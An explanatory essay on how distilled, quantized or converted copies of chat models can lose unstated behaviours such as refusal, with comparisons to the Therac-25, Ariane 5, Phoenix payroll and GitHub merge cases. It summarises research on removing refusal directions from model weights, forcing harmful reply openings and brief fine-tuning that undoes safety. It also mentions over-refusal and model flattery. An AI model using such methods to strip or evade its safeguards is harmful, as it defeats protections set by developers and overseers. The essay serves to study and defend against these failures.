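# Preserving implicit behaviours when AI models are distilled, quantized or moved to a new architecture

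## Implicit behaviour and three ways of copying a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes almost entirely from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which can continue any document. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model by teaching it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

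The model people use is often a copy of the one its developer evaluated. Large models are expensive to run, so engineers train smaller ones to imitate them, store their weights less precisely, or replace the slow parts of their architecture. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually copies of this kind, often made by a third party with a single command, and that people usually check only their capability. Here "original" means the evaluated model, and "copy" means the model derived from it and put to use.

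A model has dispositions as well as capabilities. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as declining certain requests, hedging certain claims or assuming certain things about the person asking. A copy can score as well as the original on mathematics and general knowledge but have different dispositions, and whoever made it may never find out.

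### What makes a behaviour implicit

Implicit behaviour is something a system does reliably that no specification describes and no test checks. The word "implicit" covers four conditions, and an ordinary chatbot can show all of them.

A behaviour may be implicit because nobody specified it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, describe a travel chatbot whose developer has written detailed instructions to be friendly, ask about budgets and not handle bookings, but has not mentioned visas. If the chatbot reminds a traveller to China about entry requirements, the reminder comes from the model's training, and the developer may not know that the product depends on it. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and measured how often models met them without being told. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met the unstated requirement more than 98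 per cent of the time. The share was much higher for formatting requirements and much lower for conditional ones, such as warnings about the weather. When they changed the model version but kept the same instructions, performance dropped by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Answers from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version.

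Or the developer may want the behaviour, and may even have trained it in, but have no test that fails when it disappears. Chatbots, for example, used to say they were not doctors when people asked medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 such questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The rate of explicit disclaimers fell from 26.3 per cent to 0.97 per cent. This trend is rough, because the first figure rests on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later ones average over several companies. But disclaimers also declined within one product line. When shown mammograms, GPT-4o gave a disclaimer 11.7 per cent of the time in its May 2024 version, 1.7 per cent in its August version and never in its November version. As outsiders, Sharma and colleagues could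 establish the decline by comparing old and new models, but they could not tell which design changes were responsible, and a company may have dropped the disclaimers on purpose.

A behaviour can be implicit in a third way, when no single component contains it and so nobody can copy it across as a separate part. For example, a chat model will decline to explain how to break into a house. A conventional program would do this with a filter, which an engineer could find and move along with the program, but a chat model has no such module. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had to edit every matrix that writes into the model's running internal state, in every layer, to delete refusal from the weights of open models.

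The last condition is dependence on surroundings. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues removed most of the refusal behaviour from a version of Llama-2 7B and sent it harmful requests. The model complied with 22.6 per cent of them with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and 79.9 per cent without it. Alibaba's Qwen 7B, given the same treatment, scored about the same either way, so the dependence varies between models. Copying the Llama weights without the prompt therefore changes how the chatbot behaves, even though the weights are identical. Smaller details can matter too. Kaya fixed the date in Llama's chat template, the standard text wrapped around each message, to keep test runs comparable.

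### Distillation, quantization and conversion

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. At every point in a text a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives as a standard choice. Write h for the text so far (the prompt plus whatever part of the reply already exists), and T(v|h) and S(v|h) for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v. The loss is then

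L(S) = average over h of Σᵥ T(v|h) · log [ T(v|h) / S(v|h) ]

where the average runs over a chosen set of prompts and over the positions in each reply. Suppose that, after some harmful request, the teacher opens with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.9 and with "Sure" with probability 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence at that position is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Training will shrink it, provided that the request is in the set. If the set holds only mathematics problems, the 0.37 never enters the average. The student may still come to refuse as the teacher does, by generalising from what it was trained on, but the loss does not require it.

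Few people compute the full sum. A method that takes less computation is to have the teacher write replies and train the student on them as ordinary text. This is often the only option for someone who can see a teacher's text but not its probabilities. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) includes a short derivation showing that this is the same loss, estimated from one sampled token at each position. The makers of DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned smaller models this way, on roughly 800,000 samples from the large one. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) presents this as a remedy for a mismatch, since a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice at continuing from its own.

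Quantization stores a model's weights, or its working values, with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, so a 4-bit copy replaces each weight with the nearest of sixteen permitted levels. Suppose the levels run from −0.7 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4, an error of 0.03. A weight of −0.12 becomes −0.1, and one of 0.02 becomes zero. No weight inside the range changes by more than 0.05, but nearly every weight changes a little. In the format that Kaya mainly studied, each group of 64 weights has its own levels, set by a scale and an offset, and storing the scales and offsets brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. The grouping matters because one large weight widens the spacing between levels for every weight in its group. If the levels had to run from −7 to 8 in steps of 1, the weight of 0.37 would become zero. Plain rounding requires no training or prompts,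 and the copy takes up about a quarter of the original's space.

Conversion replaces parts of a trained model's architecture and retrains it briefly to recover its performance. The usual target is attention, the component that lets each token draw on all the earlier ones, using compute per token that grows with the length of the text. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. In *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), the student copies all the teacher's weights outside attention, including the embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors) and the MLPs (the layers that process each position separately). It also copies the attention weights that have a counterpart in the new design. Training first minimises the squared error between each new attention block's output and that of the block it replaces. It then adjusts the whole model to match the teacher's final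 probabilities, again using the KL divergence, and finishes with longer texts. The process uses 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005 per cent of the number used to train the teacher, and costs less than $2,000 for a model with 72 billion weights. Goldstein and colleagues theorised that most of a model's knowledge is stored in the MLPs and embeddings, so they kept the learning rate on the MLPs low. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image models, where copying the MLP weights brings most of the benefit but attention has to be distilled. Neither result shows where a disposition such as refusal is stored.

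### The retention assumption

People who make copies usually report one main score and how much of it survived. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls the step from there to "the copy is as good as the original" the retention assumption. Let m be the main score, T the teacher and S the student. Let c stand for any other capability that matters in use, such as knowing when to decline. The assumption is that

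m(S) ≈ m(T) implies c(S) ≈ c(T), for every relevant c.

Two student models can get the same score on a test and still behave differently outside it. For example, they could give identical answers to a thousand mathematics questions even if only one of them would help with any burglary.

Wang's picture of distillation as a lossy projection explains why richer training signals do not repair the inference. Imagine listing everything one could observe about a model M on an input x: its answer, its confidence, whether it declines, which sources it cites. Call the list Φ(M, x). Training and evaluation use only some of the entries. Write P for the operation that keeps those entries and discards the rest. Distillation aims at

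P Φ(S, x) ≈ P Φ(T, x), for x drawn from the distillation prompts,

and this leaves Φ(S, x) free to differ from Φ(T, x) in every entry that P discards. A ball and a cylinder can cast the same round shadow. The restriction on x matters as much as the restriction on entries, since two models may agree on everything observable for homework questions and on very little for medical emergencies. For that reason Wang defines the loss of a capability c as the average difference between teacher and student on inputs where c matters, which may be nothing like the inputs used in training.

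Wang writes only about distillation, but the argument also applies to quantization and to conversion between architectures. Plain rounding matches no outputs and relies on keeping the weights close to the originals to preserve behaviour. Conversion matches both the internal outputs of each block and the final probabilities, but it does so on general text, which may contain few of the exchanges in which a chat model's dispositions show.

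The assumption might be a useful rule of thumb even if it does not always hold. A copy whose probabilities matched the original's on every possible text would have all the same dispositions, and a copy that comes close on a wide range of texts probably has most of them. How well the assumption works depends on whether the main score and the other behaviours tend to move together, and they do not always. Sharma and colleagues found that, across models, accuracy in reading medical images was negatively correlated with the rate of disclaimers (−0.64). Those models were successive products and not copies of one another, so the figure does not measure the effect of copying, but it does show that a behaviour can disappear while a score rises.

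A copy can also differ from the original without being worse. A student may over-refuse (wrongly decline harmless requests) less often than its teacher, and most users would call that an improvement. Wang accepts this, and also that a narrow, low-risk task may need little evaluation beyond the main score. The proposal that follows is for a short published statement of what a student lost and why the loss is tolerable, which requires only that someone check for losses.

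### How a chat model holds its refusals

Refusal is the disposition whose internal workings researchers have studied most closely, and two findings from 2024 shaped how they think about it. The first is that refusal depends largely on the opening words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that when chat models were given 330 harmful instructions, nearly all their replies opened with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but forcing its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1 per cent. The base model can already continue a refusal because its training text contains enough examples, so safety training only has to add the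 opening.

Safety training had mostly changed how the chat models' replies began. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at each token position in harmful replies. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. So once a chat model has begun to comply, it behaves much like its base model. When replies were started with a few harmful tokens, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 per cent. Further training could also quickly undo the change to the opening. Six updates on a hundred harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

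Nobody designed this, and nothing in the training procedure specifies how deep into a reply safety should reach. People who write example refusals do not write ones that begin by complying and then break off. During reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the procedure to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later explained the effect mathematically. If the base model already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its output probabilities at that position, which governs how much training can change them, is smaller than C·√(2ε) for some constant C. When ε is 0.005, the bound is a tenth of C. After "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is predictable, so ε is small and the model learns almost nothing from the later tokens. In the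 two Llama base models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the later probabilities were far higher than those for the first few tokens but levelled off well short of certainty, so the real effect is weaker than the idealised one in the theorem.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in several newer open model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer harmful openings, but its refusals also failed as the opening grew. In the same experiments, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5 per cent accuracy by reading the model's internal state at the template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. This worked even deep into a harmful reply, when the model's text no longer showed any reluctance. Ordinary safety training commonly concentrates refusal in the first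 tokens, but different training can spread it further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that reordering the training examples roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens, with most of the gain surviving well past the opening. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a change sustained through the whole reply in models that reason before answering.

The refusal that Qi and colleagues quote as typical is 325 tokens long. Its first five tokens determine whether the model refuses at all, but a distillation loss averaged over positions gives them only about 1.5 per cent of the weight.

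The second finding concerns the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that it computes at each layer as it reads and writes. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and averaged the activations for each group at the point just before the reply begins. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless ones

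They computed r at many layers and positions and kept the one that controlled refusal best, called the refusal direction. To remove it, they replaced every activation x with x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one, so that activations could no longer vary along that direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, this sharply cut refusals of harmful requests and left other abilities nearly intact. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Many components write to this direction, so refusal can be controlled through it even though no single component produces refusal. As with the first tokens, this behaviour emerged from training without any developer designing it, and researchers found it afterwards.

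Later studies found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched by optimisation instead of averaging and found several directions that work independently of one another, along with cones of directions that all control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of non-compliance, from declining to assist with a crime to saying that a question is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, but adding any of them has a similar effect, making the model refuse more of everything. Removing the safety direction is more selective. Refusals on safety grounds collapse, but the model still declines roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that it ought to decline for other reasons, in a test built so that the unmodified model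 declines half. A copy could therefore lose one kind of refusal and keep another, and a test that covers only one kind could miss the loss.

Recognising harm and refusing are also separate. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in a review of this research in *Minionese* (2026), found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed that a model can still register a request as harmful while complying with it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced both through the training of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. The directions that encode moral content were fully formed by the end of pretraining, and post-training only rotated them. The refusal direction was nearly new: its cosine with its closest forerunner in the base model was 0.155, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated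 one. Deleting it cut the refusal rate in the test from 25 per cent to zero and barely changed the model's moral judgements. The causal part of this work covers only one model, and a less direct comparison suggests that Llama's refusals draw on moral content more broadly. If OLMo-3 is typical, though, a copy can pass a test of moral judgement even if it no longer refuses harmful requests.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that the refusal direction is one of the directions along which activations vary least. Conversion fits its new attention blocks by minimising squared error, which penalises mistakes according to their size. In theory, a copy that lost all variation along the refusal direction would therefore have only slightly higher error. Whether this happens in real conversions has to be measured.

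Both findings of 2024 came from models that answer immediately. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and showed that whether the model refuses depends partly on what that chain contains. They sampled several chains for each prompt and several replies for each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied much more than replies that also shared a chain. Removing a refusal direction from these models still increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 per cent.

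## Therac-25 and Ariane 5: safety conditions outside the reused code

The same Llama weights behave differently with and without their system prompt. Similarly, engineers can move a conventional software component into a new system unchanged and still lose the old system's safety, if that safety came from something outside the component. This happened with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in the 1980s and on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

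### The Therac-25

In late 1982 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) released the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, using a beam current about a hundred times greater than in electron treatment. A turntable moved magnets into the beam's path to spread it for electron treatment, or the target and a flattening filter for X-rays. In a third position, a mirror and a light helped the operator line up the patient, and the beam was never supposed to fire. The basic hazard was that the beam could fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

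*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the design back to the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which AECL had developed with a French company, CGR. Both were versions of older CGR machines that clinics had run without a computer. Adding a computer made them more convenient to use, but they kept their hardware interlocks (devices that physically stop the beam in an unsafe state). The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored how the electron beam was spreading. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and chose to rely on software rather than duplicate all this hardware.

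One programmer developed the Therac-25 software over several years from the Therac-6 program, and AECL also borrowed Therac-20 routines for electron mode. The company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines until after the accidents. A safety analysis in March 1983 left out software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It still gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

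On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for "e" for electron. It was a common slip, since most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields, reaching the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The console showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

The accident depended on the timing of several routines that ran at once and shared variables. The keyboard routine stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable. The data-entry routine used one byte to look up the beam settings, then started setting the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was meant to check for edits during this time, but it did so only while a certain flag was on. A timing subroutine, which ran several times because there were several magnets, turned the flag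 off at the end of its first run. Any edit after that had no effect on the beam settings. When the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine checked whether the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen. It had, so the program moved on without looking up the settings again. A separate routine had read the other byte, which did reflect the correction, and had moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam was still set for X-rays, and the program apparently had no check that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

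This patient was prescribed 180 rads. A typical treatment is about 200, and 1,000 can be fatal if the whole body receives it. Later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area of about a centimetre. The dense beam saturated the detectors that measured the dose, so the console showed an underdose, only 6 of the 202 units requested. It also displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and let the operator continue by pressing one key. Operators were used to harmless pauses, and she pressed the key as the patient was getting up to find help. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, she made the same correction for another patient, who died within the month.

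After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce it at will. The malfunction depended on typing speed, and Hager had to practise before he could edit fast enough to trigger it. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the editing had to be fast. The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, and a tester who typed slowly could have worked much longer without seeing the malfunction.

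A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the Therac-25 prepared for a treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. If Class3 was nonzero, the program checked the turntable. Zero meant that everything was in order, so the program skipped the check. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position and happened to press "set" at one of those moments. The beam came on at the full 25 million electron volts with no target in place and nothing to spread it. AECL estimated that each of two exposures delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, against a prescribed total of 86. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose. AECL corrected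 the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

The eleven installed machines gave six massive overdoses, and Leveson and Turner could tie only three of the six to a particular fault. AECL had blamed one of the other three, in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty switch, though its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It told hospitals that its repair had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns a few months later, in December 1985, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

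The older Therac-20 also had the data-entry fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and tried to reproduce the problem on a Therac-20, at first without success. His centre used the machine for teaching, and he had noticed that it blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. New students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses and that the same bug was the cause. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so for years the fault had been only a nuisance.

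Long experience with the old routines was therefore weak evidence of how they would behave on a machine without those circuits. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached a similar view. AECL had offered a simple software fix for the Yakima fault, but the FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable because its reviewers could not be sure of finding every other fault. The final repairs included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse above the safe level. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that engineers were still often replacing hardware safety devices with software in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants.

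### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in the inertial reference system, which engineers had carried over from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. This unit measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the measurements to the main computer, which steers the rocket. Ariane 5 had two of these units, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software.

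Before launch, the unit must align itself by finding the directions of gravity and north. The alignment software calculates the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. During the flight, the value exceeded that limit, and the conversion raised an error that the program had no code to handle.

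The engineers had searched the software for operations that could raise such an error and identified seven variables at risk. They protected only four because the unit's computer had a maximum workload target of 80 per cent. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose path over the first 40 seconds kept the value well below the limit, but horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast on Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no justification for the choice in the source code and no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The project partners had agreed to the assumption, but it was buried in so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

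The alignment calculation also served no purpose after lift-off, because it assumes that the rocket is standing still. It continued because of an Ariane 4 requirement that was more than ten years old. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the ground equipment needed time to take back control. Running the alignment for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode let the crew restart the count without aligning from scratch, which takes 45 minutes or more. They had used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it for commonality, and the board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

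Even then, the error need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This makes sense for a random hardware failure, because the backup is probably still working. But the backup was running the same software on the same flight, so it had hit the same error and shut down about 0.05 seconds before the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, so it swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces then broke up the rocket.

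Nobody had tested the unit on an Ariane 5 trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier had no specification to test against. Simulations of the complete flight used software models in place of the two units. The original plan had included the real units, but the project team dropped it in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified already and partly for technical reasons, such as the limited precision of the simulated signals. The board accepted the arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for the new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

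Comparing the old and new units on Ariane 4 data would probably have shown nothing wrong, because their software was practically the same. The test needed data from Ariane 5.

### What the old systems supplied

In both cases the reused code contained a fault that the old system had made harmless, but the protection worked differently. The relationship can be written as

P(accident) = P(trigger) × P(nothing stops the result | trigger)

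where the trigger is whatever input sets off the fault. On the Therac-20 the trigger was common, at least when students were at the keyboard, but the circuits kept the second probability close to zero. On Ariane 4 the first probability was close to zero, and the unit would have shut down just the same if the value had ever gone over the limit. A long record without accidents shows that the product is small. It does not show which factor is responsible, and moving the code can change either one.

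The difference also affects whether anyone finds the fault in time. A barrier may leave traces when it acts, as when blown fuses led Borger to the Therac-20 bug. Ariane 4's flights left no such traces because the rocket's trajectory never produced the dangerous value. Its successful flights therefore couldn't show engineers what the software would do above the limit. They had to know that the limit existed and check whether the new rocket would stay below it.

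Ariane 5 also shows that a copy can preserve too much. Nothing was missing from the software, and the failure came from a calculation that the engineers could have switched off at lift-off, as the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board later recommended. The board also told the project to "identify all implicit assumptions made by the code and its justification documents" and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

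### Counterparts in a language model

A filter around a chat model resembles the Therac-20's circuits. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says these trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Testing Fable 5 through its public interface therefore measures the model and its filter together, but a copy of the weights would not include the filter.

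The arrangement may also depend on the second model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the safeguards redirect certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. If Opus 4.8's limits help make the product safe, replacing it with a stronger model could remove a safety condition even if Fable 5 and the filter stayed the same.

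A system prompt is closer to the Ariane 4 trajectory, because it is part of the input and restricts the situations the model is exposed to. A developer who tests a model only with a safety prompt learns little about how it will behave for someone who downloads the weights and writes a different prompt.

The order in which text is generated could be another outside condition. Most chat models write from left to right, so the first words of a refusal steer the rest. The procedure that runs the model sets this order, and a copy that fills in words in a different order may refuse less reliably. A safety condition can also be part of the training process, like the reward signal that had restrained flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

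Researchers disagree about how much of a model's safety lies outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Leveson and Turner concluded something similar about software. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The evidence on refusal fits Cullen's view better, since editing the weights weakens refusal and removing the prompt weakens it further.

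The comparison with Ariane 5 fails in one respect. The software reached the new rocket practically unchanged, so the danger came from its new surroundings. Distillation, quantization and conversion change the model itself, often while its surroundings change too. If they remove a disposition from the weights, restoring the original filter and prompt will not bring it back.

The other difference is that engineers can read a program line by line, but they cannot read a model's billions of weights that way. The Ariane engineers could search their code for risky conversions and list seven variables, and AECL could trace the Yakima overdose to a single byte. A model's safety may depend on a safety prompt coming before the request, or on the opening words already being fixed, but these conditions are not written in the weights. Researchers can find some internal structure, such as the refusal direction,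 but they cannot inspect the weights and list everything the model's safety depends on. They have to look for these conditions by experiment, for instance by removing the prompt or forcing a different opening and measuring what changes.

Reading the code did not guarantee safety either. The Ariane engineers found the dangerous variable and misjudged it. A consultant who later inspected the Therac-25 software found no faulty path through the routines for beam scanning and energy selection. Leveson and Turner recount that the code was too complex for much confidence in that result, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. An equally independent barrier is harder to build for a chat model, because a filter has to judge what a request is about, while the interlocks could check a physical state of the machine, such as the turntable's position. Anthropic acknowledges that its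 own filter sometimes catches harmless requests.

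## Recovering unwritten requirements: Phoenix, GitHub merges and Bun

The Therac-25 and Ariane 5 engineers reused old code in new systems. More often, an organisation replaces old code with new code that has to do the same job. Its engineers then have to find out everything the old program did that people still need, much of which may not be in any specification. This is called requirements recovery.

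Engineers can look for unwritten requirements in the documents and the code, ask the people who work with the system, and watch it run. Documents show what their writers intended at the time, but they go out of date and leave out whatever everyone took for granted. The code determines exactly what the program does, but it seldom shows why, or whether anybody still needs that behaviour. An engineer who finds a line that ignores the last byte of some files can't tell from the line alone whether it protects a customer or is a mistake. People know the reasons and the exceptions, including the errors they fix by hand, but they forget to mention what has become habit, and they eventually leave their jobs. The running system shows what happens in practice, but only for the inputs it receives, which is why Ariane 4's flights never exposed the overflow.

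Two techniques turn the running system into a test. A characterization test, a term that the programmer Michael Feathers introduced, records what the old system does, right or wrong. Suppose that an old payroll program pays $1,204.16 for a timesheet when the rules give $1,204.17. An ordinary test would expect the second figure, but a characterization test expects the first, and it fails if the new program pays a cent more. Differential testing doesn't need a stored answer. It runs both programs on the same inputs and reports

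D = { x in X : old(x) ≠ new(x) }

where X is the set of inputs tried. It cannot find a difference that only appears outside X, or a fault that both programs share.

Wrong answers are worth recording because users may depend on them. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, states that once a system has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promised. An accountant's spreadsheet, for example, may depend on the error by adding the missing cent back. Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that this dependence also gives every project a way to notice lost behaviour, because people complain, usually quickly. Those complaints come only after the new system is in use.

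### Phoenix

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The new system, Phoenix, was a customised version of the commercial product PeopleSoft, built with IBM's help. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), 30 per cent of employees had errors in their pay on 6 April 2016, weeks after the first departments switched, and about 51 per cent did a year later. By June 2017 the government had underpaid or overpaid its staff by a total of more than $520 million, and over 494,500 pay requests were waiting.

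Some of the functions Phoenix lacked were written requirements. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, had listed 984 functions that pay advisers would need. In 2012 IBM estimated that the system would cost $274 million, against an approved budget of $155 million. The executives running the project deferred or removed more than 100 important functions rather than ask for more money. One was processing retroactive pay, which an employee is owed, for example, after standing in for a superior. The executives planned to add these functions only after every department had moved to Phoenix. The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions and found that 30 were missing when departments began using the system. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests and nobody had retested them.

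The old system also depended on pay advisers, who processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. The government hoped to save $70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer of them. It eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions and set up a pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, with 460 advisers. Many experienced advisers did not move there. Advisers had previously handled an average of 184 employees' files each. The plan assumed they would handle 200 after centralisation and 400 once Phoenix was running, but by July 2015 the Miramichi advisers were handling about 150, which the auditors attributed largely to a lack of training and experience. The centre could handle about 69,000 files and already had 92,000 when the executives sent it another 92,000.

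The backlog of pay requests started growing before Phoenix launched, when the old software was still running and only the staff had changed. The old system must therefore have depended partly on the advisers' knowledge. It is hard to say how much of the later trouble came from losing the advisers, because Phoenix's missing functions and untested software caused problems at the same time.

The department could have asked the people who knew the unwritten requirements. The auditors found that it never gave the other departments a complete list of functions to review and did not draw on their experience with complicated pay requests. It invited only six departments to the final testing by pay advisers, gave them vague instructions and did not finish the tests.

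The department could also have found out by running the system. It had planned a pilot that would have tried Phoenix in one department while the old system went on paying people. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and there was no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. Those defects were a good reason to hold a pilot later. On 11 February 2016 the consulting company Gartner delivered a report that recommended starting with departments whose pay was simple and keeping the old system running in parallel. Parallel running is differential testing applied to a payroll, in which both systems calculate everyone's pay and staff investigate the differences. It would have meant a lot of extra work, since advisers who were already behind would probably have had to enter many requests twice. The executives had not considered Gartner's recommendations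 when the first 34 departments switched to Phoenix on 24 February.

### GitHub's merge code

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, made a comparison of this kind in 2015, when it replaced the code behind its merge button. Merging combines two versions of a project. The program finds the version that both came from, called the merge base, and works out what each side has changed since. If only one side changed a passage, the program takes that change. If both changed it in different ways, the program reports a conflict and leaves the decision to a person. A mistake in merging can put broken code into someone's project.

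The old code was a script built around an outdated merge method from Git, the version-control program that GitHub runs on. It was slow because it wrote temporary files to disk. The new code used libgit2, a library that does the same work in memory. According to GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things*, the engineer in charge had reviewed the new merge code thoroughly but thought it reckless to assume that it was ready, because at GitHub's scale even obscure cases were certain to come up.

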